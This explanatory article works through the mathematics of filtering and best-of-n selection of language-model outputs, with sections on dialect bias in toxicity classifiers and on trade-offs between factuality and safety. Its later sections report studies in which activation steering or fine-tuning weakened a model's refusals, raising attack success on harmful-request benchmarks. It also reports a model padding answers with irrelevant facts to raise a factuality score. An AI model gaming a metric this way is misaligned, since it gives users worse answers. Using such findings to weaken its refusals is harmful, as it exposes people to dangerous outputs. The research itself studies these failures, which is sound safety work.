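A developer may still want to change the model first, so that it wastes fewer drafts. Suppose an instruction to be cautious changes the ibuprofen probabilities to 0.10 for A, 0.70 for E and 0.20 for the three bad answers together. The acceptance rate rises from 50% to 80%, but the filter now returns A only 12.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues derive an identity for such cases. If *a* is the altered model, *g* is the filtered original and *g*′ is the filtered altered model, then

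KL(g ‖ a) = KL(g ‖ g′) − log(acceptance rate of *a*)

In this case, 0.46 = 0.24 + 0.22. The 0.24 measures how much the change has distorted the final answers, and the 0.22 measures the drafts that the system still rejects. Making the altered model closer to *g* lowers the upper bound on both. In the experiments, prompting alone preserved less of the variety in *g* than training did.

### The best-of-n distribution

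Best-of-n depends only on the order in which the judge ranks the outputs. Let F(*y*) be the probability that one draw ranks no higher than *y*, and F⁻(*y*) the probability that it ranks strictly lower. The best of *n* draws ranks no higher than *y* only if all *n* draws do, which has probability F(*y*)ⁿ. Subtracting the cases in which all of them rank lower leaves the probability that the system returns *y*:

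P(best-of-n returns *y*) = F(*y*)ⁿ − F⁻(*y*)ⁿ

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that best-of-n returns a given output, for any model with finitely many outputs, provided that no two have the same score. One draw ranks no higher than B with probability 0.80 and lower than B with probability 0.65, so best-of-four returns B with probability 0.80⁴ − 0.65⁴ = 0.23.

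| Output | Base distribution | Both filters | Best-of-four, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (careful and detailed) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| B (no warning) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.23 |
| C (false, harmful) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| D (innocuous error) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| E (vague) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Best-of-n changes the relative probabilities of outputs but, unlike a filter, removes none of them. A becomes three times as likely and E almost disappears, but 40% of the answers are still false or harmful.

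For years, researchers calculated the KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the base model as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Beirami and colleagues, who list half a dozen papers that use this formula, prove that it is an upper bound and not always exact. In the ibuprofen example with *n* = 4, the formula gives 0.64 nats, while the true value is 0.60.

The reason becomes clear if the outputs are laid along a line from 0 to 1, from worst to best, with each one occupying a stretch as long as its probability. Sampling from the model then amounts to picking a random point on the line and returning the output that covers it. Best-of-n picks *n* points and uses the highest, *u*, which has density *n u*^{n−1}. The KL divergence of that density from the uniform one is

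∫₀¹ *n u*^{n−1} log(*n u*^{n−1}) d*u* = log n − (n − 1)/n

So the formula is exact for the points. But the user receives an output, and every point in A's stretch from 0.80 to 1 produces the same answer. Best-of-n favours points near 1 over points near 0.80, which adds to the divergence given by the formula but doesn't change what the system returns. Merging points into outputs can only reduce the divergence or leave it unchanged.

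The error becomes large once there are enough draws that the system usually finds the best output, because further draws then rarely change the result. With 100 draws, the system in the example almost always returns A, and the true divergence is 1.61 nats. The formula gives 3.62, and its value would keep growing with more draws. In a simpler example from Beirami and colleagues, with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

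An OpenAI post on the mathematics of best-of-n presented the formula as exact if no single output has a positive probability. No language model strictly meets this condition, but the difference hardly matters for long answers because the model almost never writes the same text twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With four draws and no output more likely than one in a million, the error is at most 0.000024 nats. The error can be much larger for short factual questions. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula was already well above the true value at about 20 draws.

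Studies that used the formula overestimated the KL divergence between best-of-n's output distribution and the original model's. The correction therefore favours best-of-n, since it achieved the reported gains with less divergence.

### Filtering before or after ranking

Two filters can swap places, but a filter and a ranking cannot. With *n* = 4, the ibuprofen example gives three different results:

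| Procedure | Returns A | Returns E | Returns nothing | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw until four outputs pass, return the best | 87% | 13% | 0% | 8 |
| Draw four, filter them, return the best that passes | 59% | 35% | 6% | 4 |
| Draw four, pick the best, then filter it | 59% | 1% | 40% | 4 |

In the first procedure, all four candidates come from the filtered distribution, where E has probability 0.60. The system returns E only if all four are E, which has probability 0.60⁴, or 13%. This procedure needs twice as many draws on average, and many more when the acceptance rate is low.

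The second procedure often ranks fewer than four candidates, since an average of two survive. It returns A whenever A is among the four draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.80⁴. If all four draws fail, it returns nothing, and in the remaining cases it returns E.

The third procedure also returns A whenever the system draws it, because A ranks first and passes, but it differs on sets without A. If the four drafts are B, E, E and E, the judge chooses B, the filter rejects it, and the system returns nothing although it has three acceptable answers. The procedure's advantage is that the classifiers examine one draft instead of four. With a single draft, as in Anthropic's safeguards for Claude, the last two procedures are the same.

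If the system in the third procedure starts again with four new drafts whenever the filter rejects its choice, it eventually returns A about 99% of the time, after an average of 6.7 draws. It returns A more often than the first procedure and needs fewer draws. The vague answer, E, can win only if all four drafts are E, because a single bad answer (B, C or D) outranks it and causes the system to start again.

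This depends on the judge ranking A highest. If the judge ranked B above A, drawing more candidates before filtering would lead to more rejections. With 20 drafts, B would be among them 96% of the time, the judge would choose it, and the filter would reject it. Filtering first avoids this because the judge sees only answers that pass. It therefore seems the safer default when developers do not know whether the answers the judge ranks highest will pass.

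When outputs are filtered before they are ranked, the Pythagorean identity splits the KL divergence from the original distribution into a part from filtering and a part from ranking. Drawing until four outputs pass the filters and returning the best gives a divergence of 1.17 nats, with 0.69 from filtering and 0.48 from ranking. In general, the total is at most −log Z + log n − (n − 1)/n, where Z is the probability that an output passes the filters and n is the number of passing outputs drawn.

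### Resampling a prompt or discarding it

So far the system has had one prompt and has drawn again after each rejection. Someone building a training set or evaluating a model has many prompts, and may find it simpler to draw one output for each and discard both the prompt and the output if the output fails. The surviving outputs for any single prompt have the same distribution under both methods, but the mix of prompts differs.

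Suppose three equally common questions have acceptance rates of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05. Resampling until each has a passing answer keeps each question at one third of the total, and takes about 1, 2 and 20 draws on average. Discarding question-answer pairs that fail makes each question's share proportional to its acceptance rate, so the easiest question makes up 63% of what remains, the middle one 33% and the hardest 3%. The results look better partly because fewer of them come from difficult questions.

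KL divergence can hide this change. Over prompts and outputs together, discarding gives a divergence of −log 0.50, or 0.69 nats, because half of all pairs survive. Resampling gives a divergence equal to the average of −log Z over the three questions, or 1.25 nats. Discarding never gives the larger divergence, because it avoids the large changes that the hard questions would need.

The same shift can occur in training. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) compares two ways of teaching a model to imitate its own filtered outputs. Minimising the KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the model gives each accepted sample a weight of 1/Zₓ, where Zₓ is the acceptance rate for prompt *x*. Fine-tuning on the accepted samples omits this weight. For a single prompt, the omission changes only the size of the training step, but across prompts, one with an acceptance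 rate of 0.95 has 19 times as much influence as one with a rate of 0.05. Developers can correct this by restoring the weight or by keeping the same number of accepted outputs for each prompt. Neither remedy works for a prompt with no accepted outputs.

The problem arises in evaluations even when filters are lenient. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares the outputs of many models after removing refusals, answers that break off, and text that leaked from the system. The filter removed 3.46% of one Gemma model's outputs and 0.93% of another's. Because the losses were uneven across models and prompts, each comparison includes only prompts for which every model had at least 30 valid responses left. Using the same prompts for every model makes the comparison fair, but the results are less informative about prompts that models often fail to answer. The effect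 on the averages is probably small because so few outputs were rejected, but a filter that rejected half of them would need more care.

### Filters as a limit of reward maximisation

Developers who train a model on a reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the original, as Meta did with Llama 2-Chat. The model then tries to maximise

(average reward) − β × KL(p ‖ π)

where β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible distribution multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward:

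p\*(*y* | *x*) = π(*y* | *x*) e^{r(x, y)/β} / Z_β

Z_β is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that p\* maximizes the objective. Written in terms of p\*, the objective is β log Z_β − β × KL(p ‖ p\*). The first term doesn't depend on *p*, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when *p* equals p\*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief. The base distribution is the prior, the exponential of the reward measures how well each output fits the evidence that it is good, and p\* is the posterior. A filter is then the extreme case in which the evidence rules out some outputs and does not distinguish between the rest.

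Suppose the reward is 1 for an output that passes both filters and 0 for one that fails. The formula then multiplies the weight of each passing output by e^{1/β}. In the ibuprofen example, where half of the base distribution fails, failing answers still make up 27% of the optimum when β is 1. Their share is 0.7% at β = 0.2 and about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the optimum approaches the filtered distribution as β approaches zero, so penalised training that reached its optimum would closely match filtering if the penalty were small enough.

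Adding a quality score Q gives a target distribution proportional to π × *b*₁ × *b*₂ × e^{Q/β}, which combines filtering with a gentler form of ranking. With β = 0.5, the system would return A 73% of the time and E 27%. Lowering β further makes A more likely, much as increasing *n* does in best-of-*n*.

Best-of-n comes close to this kind of optimum but doesn't match it. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the two optimise the same objective asymptotically. Beirami and colleagues compare them on a model with three outputs, whose probabilities from worst to best are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, using the chance of beating an output from the base model as the reward. The two distributions can look very different, but best-of-n achieves nearly the highest preference rate possible for its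 KL divergence.

A threshold on the quality score does worse than best-of-n by that measure. For the same three outputs, a threshold that removes only the worst one gives a preference rate of 65% over the base at 0.36 nats, while best-of-three gives 68% at 0.32. The threshold does better when the methods are compared by number of draws. A threshold that accepts only the best output needs ten draws on average and gives a preference rate of 95%, whereas best-of-ten gives 83%, because it must return an output even when none of its ten draws is the best one. The better method therefore depends on whether the developer wants to stay close to the base model or save computation.

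### Requiring a property in a share of outputs

Some properties are desirable in a set share of outputs and not in all of them. A model that writes biographies should not write only about women, but nor should it write only about men. No single biography is at fault, so a filter cannot help. Khalifa and colleagues introduced distributional control for such cases. The developer states what share of outputs should have each property, and the target is the distribution that meets these shares while staying as close as possible to the base in KL divergence. For a requirement on one property, the solution has the form

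p(*y*) ∝ π(*y*) e^{λφ(y)}

where φ(*y*) is 1 if the output has the property and 0 otherwise. This is the optimum of penalised reward maximisation again, with φ as the reward and λ in place of 1/β. The difference lies in what the developer chooses. In reward maximisation the developer sets β and accepts whatever share results, whereas in distributional control the developer sets the share and calculates λ. Requiring the property in every output sends λ to infinity and turns the formula back into a filter.

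A system can apply both kinds of requirement at once. Suppose every ibuprofen answer must be factual, but only 90% need to be harmless. The factuality filter leaves A, B and E, of which 77% by probability are harmless. Raising that share to 90% gives A a probability of 0.36, B 0.10 and E 0.54. A system can produce this distribution by always accepting A and E and accepting B 37% of the time. The harm requirement then adds 0.06 nats of KL divergence, compared with 0.26 nats for a full filter. A 90% share is a poor choice for a serious harm, because one user in ten still receives the answer without its warning. For tone, length or the balance of subjects, a share may be what the developer wants.

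Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, only 7.4% of which were about women. They set a target of 50%, and training raised the share to about 36%. When they also required every biography to be about a scientist, the share of scientists rose from 1.2% to 74.7% and the share of women reached 28.8%. These results fall short of the targets because the trained model only approximates the distribution the formula defines.

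Selecting among the trained model's outputs can close much of the gap between the model and the target distribution. Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) used *disco*, a software toolkit for these methods, with a target that required every GPT-2 output to contain the word "amazing". The word occurred in about 0.1% of the original model's texts. Training raised this share to 57% and left the model 1.47 nats from the target. They then accepted each output with a probability that depended on how much more likely it was under the target than under the trained model. This kept only 10% of the samples, but all of them contained the word, and their distribution was 0.08 nats from the target.

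For models that respond to prompts, the toolkit calculates one value of λ for all prompts together, so the required share holds on average rather than for each prompt. A system could give harmless answers 90% of the time overall but only half the time when asked about medicines.

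## How does a second property change what is selected?

Each filter in the ibuprofen example makes the vague answer, E, more common and lowers mean quality. E makes up 30% of the base distribution, 46% of the answers that pass the factuality filter, and 60% of those that pass both.

| Filters in place | Share of A | Share of E | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 0.595 |
| Factuality only | 31% | 46% | 0.554 |
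| Harm only | 33% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Both | 40% | 60% | 0.48 |

Average quality falls, even though A also becomes more common, because the judge gives the rejected answers, B, C and D, a mean quality of 0.71, against 0.48 for A and E. The classifiers in this example make no errors, so better classifiers would not prevent the drop.

E passes both filters because one rejects only answers that state something false and the other rejects only answers that do harm. Neither requires an answer to contain anything, so an empty answer would pass both.

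Longer answers are less likely to pass even when each claim is as reliable as those in short answers. Suppose a model writes answers with two claims and answers with 20 claims equally often, and each claim has a 5% chance of being false. A factuality filter that makes no mistakes then accepts 90% of the short answers and 36% of the long ones, so the short answers' share rises from 50% to 72%. If each claim also has a 2% chance of being harmful, independently of whether it is true, adding a harm filter raises the short answers' share to 78%.

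### When a second filter leaves a feature unchanged

The same arithmetic works for any feature of an output, such as its length, its dialect or whether it mentions women. Among the outputs that passed the first filter, the second changes the feature's share as follows:

new share = old share × (pass rate of outputs with the feature) / (pass rate of all outputs)

For E, this gives 0.46 × 1/0.77 = 0.60. The share stays the same only if, among outputs that passed the first filter, those with the feature pass the second at the same rate as the rest. For a numerical feature such as quality, the mean changes by the covariance between the feature and passing the second filter, divided by the pass rate.

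A second filter can change how common a feature is among the outputs that pass the first filter, even if the feature and the second filter are independent in the base distribution. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and half of the answers of each length are harmful. A harm filter on its own leaves the share of long answers at 50%. If a factuality filter runs first and rejects only half of the long harmful answers, because those often contain invented details, long answers fall to 43% of what remains. The harm filter then raises their share back to 50%. Developers who test a new filter on unfiltered outputs can therefore misjudge its effect in the full system.

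### How much a correlation matters

A simple model shows how selecting on one score moves another. Suppose that quality Q and safety S both follow normal distributions, and measure each in standard deviations from its mean. Their correlation r, between −1 and 1, describes how closely they rise and fall together. Quality then splits into a part that depends on safety and a part that doesn't:

Q = rS + √(1 − r²) ε

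Here ε is random variation independent of S. Selecting on safety changes the distribution of S but not that of ε, so mean quality changes by r times the change in mean safety. Keeping the safer half of the outputs raises mean safety by √(2/π), or 0.80 standard deviations, which changes mean quality by 0.80r.

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and safety have correlation r, choosing the highest-quality output of 16 therefore shifts mean safety by 1.77r standard deviations.

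| Result | r = 0.3 | r = 0 | r = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mean quality after keeping the safer half | +0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Change in mean safety after best-of-16 on quality | +0.53 | 0 | −0.53 |
| Harmful outputs after best-of-16, if 10% of the base is harmful | 3% | 10% | 22% |
| Outputs in the upper half on both scores | 30% | 25% | 20% |

The third row counts an output as harmful if its safety score is in the lowest tenth of the base distribution. By that definition, best-of-16 more than doubles the rate of harmful outputs, even though a correlation of −0.3 is weak enough to miss in a plot of a few dozen outputs. A small shift in the mean can have a large effect on rare outcomes because most of the outputs that cross such a threshold start out close to it.

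Best-of-16 has a larger side effect than the filter only because it selects more strongly. A filter that kept only the safest tenth would move mean quality by 1.75r, about as far as best-of-16 moves mean safety. Correlation also affects the computation needed, as the last row shows. To find one output above the median on both scores, a system needs 3.4 draws on average when r is 0.3 and 5.0 when r is −0.3.

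Real scores are rarely this regular, and a correlation alone may not show its cause. In the ibuprofen example, the correlation between quality and harmlessness is −0.43, which suggests that harmless answers tend to be worse. But without E, a vague answer, the harmless answers have a mean quality of 0.80 and the harmful ones 0.74. The apparent conflict comes entirely from E, so a developer who wants to remove the conflict should start with that answer.

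### Trade-offs that selection creates

Selection can also produce a correlation between properties that were independent. Suppose a model's outputs are either good or poor and either safe or unsafe, and all four combinations are equally common. A system gives one point for being good and one for being safe, and keeps every output with at least one point. It removes only the outputs that are both poor and unsafe. Among the rest, every poor output is safe, but only half of the good ones are. Someone who looked only at these outputs would wrongly conclude that the model's good outputs are less likely to be safe than its poor ones.

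Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in 1946. It can arise whenever a high score on one property makes up for a low score on another. For example, a low-quality output is then selected only if it is very safe.

The normal model gives the size of the effect. If Q and S are independent, their sum and their difference are independent too. Selecting on the sum makes the selected sums more alike but leaves the differences as spread out as before. Let *v* be the variance of the sum after selection as a fraction of its variance before. The correlation between quality and safety among the selected outputs is then

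((1 + r)v − (1 − r)) / ((1 + r)v + (1 − r))

where r is again the correlation in the base distribution. Best-of-16 on the sum reduces *v* to about 0.295. With r = 0, the selected outputs from many prompts show a correlation of −0.54. With r = 0.3, the correlation among them is −0.29, so two properties that go together in the model's outputs appear to conflict in the returned ones.

Sparrow's product of scores can have the same effect, because multiplying scores amounts to adding their logarithms. Best-of-n on a single reward model can too, if its score combines accuracy, safety and style.

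When a system applies separate thresholds, keeping every output with quality above *a* and safety above *b*, scores that were independent before selection stay independent, because each threshold limits one score without regard to the other. The same is true if the system filters on safety and then returns the candidate with the highest quality. If the scores are jointly normal and correlated, the two thresholds can change the strength of the correlation but cannot reverse its sign.

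Developers need scores for all the sampled outputs, including the rejected ones, to find out whether a model really trades one property for another. A log of returned answers is not enough if the system chose them by a weighted score. A similar problem can affect comparisons between published models if developers release only those that do well overall.

### Dialects and groups

A filter can change how common a feature is even when nobody meant to select on that feature. Toxicity filters are the best-studied case. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran tweets through Perspective API, a widely used classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. It gave scores above 0.5 to 27.9% of tweets in African-American English and 15.4% of tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English.

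A filter with its threshold at 0.5 would therefore accept 72.1% of the tweets in African-American English and 84.6% of those in the other dialect. If a model wrote equally often in both dialects and its outputs had the same pass rates as the tweets, African-American English would fall from 50% to 46% of the accepted text. A second filter with the same pass rates among the remaining outputs would reduce its share to 42%.

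The tweets alone do not prove that the classifier was wrong, because the two sets contained different messages. Human ratings of the text that models generated from the tweets are more informative. Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web pages after removing every page that Perspective API scored above 0.05, which left 22% of the pages. They then sampled 25 continuations of each tweet. At least one continuation scored as toxic for 22% of the tweets in African-American English and 14% of the others. Human raters who read 100 samples for each dialect found little toxicity in either, with average scores of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard errors were about as large as the scores, so a small difference could have gone undetected, but the ratings do not support the classifier's ranking of the two dialects.

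A second experiment controlled for content by using pairs of tweets with the same meaning in both dialects. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four ways to make GPT-2 less toxic, one of which drew ten continuations and returned the one a classifier rated least toxic. Crowdworkers compared the results with the original model's continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity but made the continuations worse, more so for prompts in African-American English, where every method was more likely than the original model to change the subject.

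Stronger detoxification widened the gap. One of the four methods, GeDi, changes the probability of each token by an adjustable amount as the model writes. Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Without detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on the matching tweets in White-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. The figure does not apply to joint selection, because GeDi does not filter finished outputs, but a stricter filter would probably widen a gap in the same direction.

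Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the labels that toxicity classifiers learn from. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments are also aimed at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear more often in toxic examples than in others, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

A second filter of the same kind can make such errors more prominent. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all text that Welbl and colleagues sampled from their standard model, and in 4.1% of the text from that model that Perspective API scored above 0.5. For the model trained on heavily filtered pages, it appeared in 30.2% of the text above that score. The first round of filtering had removed much of the real toxicity, so false positives made up more of what the classifier still flagged. Human ratings confirmed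 that, after the strongest interventions, most of the text classified as likely to be toxic was not. Adding another similar filter at that point would mostly remove harmless text, much of it about minorities.

Welbl and colleagues also show that a common test can miss this kind of damage. Researchers often measure a model's loss, which is lower when the model gives real text a higher probability, and check whether an intervention raises it more for some groups than for others. But if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss on a text of *n* tokens by at most −(ln ε)/n per token, because the filter acts once per text and the loss is averaged over all the tokens. Suppose a filter accepts texts about women only once in 100 million tries and accepts everything else. The filtered model would almost never produce a text about women, yet the loss on a 500-token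 text about a woman would rise by at most 0.037 nats per token.

In one paper's test, choosing the least toxic of four samples raised the loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 for each of six groups (male actors, female actors and four ethnic groups). Much worse bias could produce increases just as small. Counting how often each group appears in the selected outputs would test for bias more directly.

The judge can add its own bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They then used software rules to translate the prompts and responses into the dialect they call African American Language. The models chose the better response 4 percentage points less often on average in the translated version, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

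All 17 models also gave higher scores to the original texts than to their translations into African American Language. This result is less certain because speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of one of the two translation tools' output at only 3 out of 5, so the lower scores may reflect awkward writing. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 models gave higher average scores to African American Language. However, the models scored these texts without a prompt, whereas reward models normally score responses to one. The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a general preference against the dialect. In a system that filters and then ranks, that loss could give speakers of the dialect worse selections even if the filter treated them fairly.

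Both 2021 papers recommend less biased classifiers, and Xu and colleagues suggest better annotation or training methods that tolerate biased labels. Neither group tested these remedies. Distributional control, which keeps the share of outputs with a given feature at a chosen level, could in principle restore a dialect's share, but it needs a reliable way to recognise the dialect and would not make the classifier more accurate.

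### Stereotypes and "I don't know"

Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but checking single responses against it cannot reveal a bias that appears only across many responses, such as rarely mentioning women when users ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues therefore compared the prompted Chinchilla with the version trained on preferences and rules, using questions designed to reveal reliance on stereotypes.

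The bias score is 0 when stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers are equally common, and 1 when every answer that takes a side is stereotyped. After training, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender, a test of whom a pronoun refers to. The change was larger on BBQ, which asks about people from different social groups. Some BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer, so the right response is "I don't know". For these questions, the score also accounts for how often the model gives some other answer. It rose in 10 of 11 categories, and the average went from 0.05 to 0.10.

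Training had made the model less willing to say "I don't know", and its accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell from 87% to 65%. Its error rate was therefore 2.7 times as high, while its average bias score only doubled. Judging by these averages, the wrong answers were no more stereotyped than before, but the model gave many more of them.

The filters in the ibuprofen example do the opposite. Forbidding errors favours an answer that makes no definite claim, whereas Sparrow's training led the model to give a definite answer more often, perhaps because raters like to receive one. Glaese and colleagues measured this change in the trained model but did not test whether reranking the prompted model's drafts has the same effect. Best-of-n on a preference score could have that effect if raters prefer a confident guess to "I don't know". A factuality filter would help only if it rejected unsupported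 guesses, and it may be unable to show that a guess about an ambiguous question is false.

### Do safe and factual outputs get shorter?

Some evidence suggests that selecting for safety favours outputs that say less. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* that safe outputs from models without safety training tend to be shorter and simpler than unsafe ones. They base this on a handful of examples and did not quantify or test the pattern. In one example, someone asked for a named person's credit card numbers, the model only repeated the request, and two safety classifiers labelled the response safe.

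Deng and colleagues also used best-of-n with a safety reward. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the average rate of unsafe responses from 41% to 25%. It also increased the proportion of partial refusals on XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution. Partial refusals pass a safety filter for much the same reason that vague answers do.

A model can raise its factuality score by adding safe but irrelevant facts as well as by saying less. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning, a model trained only to make a higher proportion of accurate claims improved by 24.7 percentage points on that measure and gave more supported facts per answer than before. But it won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model, apparently because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. Training can teach a model to add such facts, while a filter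 can only choose among the answers the model already writes.

### Adding a third criterion

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* tried to restore the missing quality directly by adding a reward for relevance. Across six benchmarks, the proportion of accurate claims rose by 23.1 points, almost as much as without this reward, and the number of supported facts rose by 23%. The model now won 54.4% of comparisons with the original.

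Putting a much larger weight on detail brought the problem back. The model made 88% more factual claims than the original, but its win rate fell to 45.7%. The third criterion therefore has to measure whether an answer is useful, because a model can easily raise a count of facts by padding. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general preference reward and a penalty for excessive length to its factuality reward. The penalty discourages padding, but on its own it would favour vague answers, which the preference reward has to guard against.

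These are training methods, so the figures may not apply to selection. The principle also appears in work on finished outputs. LaMDA ranks candidate responses partly by how specific they are when choosing one, and the TruthfulQA benchmark reports how many answers are both truthful and informative.

In the ibuprofen example, suppose a filter for informativeness removes E before the other filters run. Mean quality then rises at every step, from 0.76 among the informative answers to 0.86 after the factuality filter and 0.90 after the harm filter. Quality no longer conflicts with the other two properties, and the user always receives A or nothing.

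The third filter lowers the share of the model's answers that pass from 50% to 20%, so a system that draws four answers returns nothing 41% of the time instead of 6%. Ranking the answers that pass the first two filters leaves the system without an answer less often, because it still returns A whenever it draws it and usually has E to return otherwise. The choice between a third filter and a ranking depends on whether a vague answer is better than none. A vague answer that tells the user to ask a pharmacist may be better, while one that merely sounds reassuring could be worse than an open refusal.

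## Do factuality and harmlessness work against each other?

Factuality and harmlessness are positively correlated in the ibuprofen example. If they were independent, 39% of the model's answers would be both factual and harmless (0.65 × 0.60), but 50% are. Rejecting every false answer raises the share of harmless ones from 60% to 77%, mostly because answer C is both false and harmful. But the example is invented, and some researchers argue that the two properties conflict in real models.

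The claim that factuality and harmlessness work against each other can mean three things. One is that few outputs are both factual and harmless, which anyone can test by labelling a sample for each property and counting those that have both. A low count doesn't prove a conflict, because if each property holds for 10% of outputs and the two are independent, both hold for only 1%.

Working against each other could also mean that selecting for one property makes the other rarer. This happens exactly when the joint acceptance rate is below the product of the two separate rates, and it then happens whichever property is selected for. The same labelled sample would show whether this is the case.

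The argument can also mean that training a model to be more truthful makes it more harmful, or that training it to be less harmful makes it less truthful. Training changes the base distribution, sometimes on prompts very different from those used in training, so researchers have to test the model before and after. A filter doesn't change the base distribution, so rejecting false answers about ibuprofen cannot make a model more willing to explain how to build a weapon. Most of the published evidence concerns training or other changes to the model, so it is only indirect evidence about selection.

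### Making a model more truthful

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested whether methods that make a model more truthful also make it easier to misuse. Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. They measured truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and safety on AdvBench and StrongReject, two sets of harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of responses to the harmful requests that a classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled unsafe.

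The paper starts with two existing methods that alter a model's internal activations while it writes. ITI strengthens the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that are linked to truthful answers. TruthX pushes the activations in a direction learned from truthful and untruthful text. Both methods improved truthfulness but also raised the attack success rate. With ITI, three larger or older Llama 2 models gave unsafe responses to between 8% and 26% of harmful requests, but the paper's table for these models doesn't include rates without ITI for comparison.

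Next, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small add-on to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. From this they got a "hallucination direction" in the model's activations, then steered the model in the opposite direction with increasing strength.

| Steering away from hallucination | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
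| Strength 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Strength 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Strength 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| Strength 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| Strength 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The loss in harmlessness is far larger than the gain in factuality. At strength 5, the model still gets about three in four TruthfulQA questions wrong, and it complies with most of the harmful requests.

To find out why steering against hallucination weakens refusal, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time and recorded how the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer changed. They counted a head as supporting hallucination if switching it off lowered the probability of the wrong answer more. They found the heads that support refusal in the same way, using pairs of refusals and harmful responses. The two groups overlapped, and suppressing the 20 heads most involved in both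 raised the attack success rate. They conclude that steering against hallucination weakens refusal because the two share components. The suppression test supports only half of this explanation, because they report its effect on harmful requests but not on truthfulness.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal. Standard fine-tuning on harmless commonsense questions raised attack success on AdvBench from 0.8% to 9.2%. Their remedy uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into many distinct features, to find the features involved in refusal. It then removes from each training update the part that would alter those features. Attack success fell to 0.6% on AdvBench and to zero on StrongReject. Protecting randomly chosen features instead left it at 3.1% on AdvBench, which suggests that the choice of features matters. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, attack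 success on AdvBench was 4% with the remedy and 55% with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small add-on.

The paper also claims that the remedy improves average accuracy on commonsense tasks by about 19 points over standard fine-tuning, but this seems to be an arithmetic error. The seven scores listed for standard fine-tuning average 68.7%, not the printed 56.15%, so the gain is about 6 points.

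Two results in the same paper are evidence against a general trade-off between factuality and harmlessness. With the remedy, the model did slightly better than the original on both truthfulness and safety. Its score on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test was 36.5, compared with 34.8 for the original. When trained with LoRA on harmless data, the model did worse on both truthfulness and safety.

### Is truthfulness the cause?

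*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), a later paper, instead attributes the loss of safety to the angle between the steering direction and the direction in the activations that controls refusal. Steering weakens safety when it opposes the refusal direction, whatever trait it is meant to change.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) supports this by showing that a steering direction that only shortens answers also raised the average attack success rate. A small correction to the direction brought the rate back down, often below that of the unsteered model, and kept the intended effect. If shortening answers has a similar effect on safety, truthfulness itself is probably not to blame. Mahmoud and colleagues' steering results include no unrelated direction for comparison, so they cannot rule out a cause other than truthfulness.

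A hallucination direction learned from wrong TruthfulQA answers may also partly capture how those answers are written. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) shows that a simple classifier can tell right from wrong answers in the two-choice version of TruthfulQA 69% of the time using only surface features, such as negation, hedging and length. It also provides a subset of 476 questions on which these features hardly help.

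Even Mahmoud and colleagues' example of a truthful response is doubtful. In it, a model answers a question about crime and ethnicity with rates for six groups, which it attributes to the FBI. All six rates end in either 44.6 or 44.9. This pattern is very unlikely in real statistics, so the model probably made the rates up.

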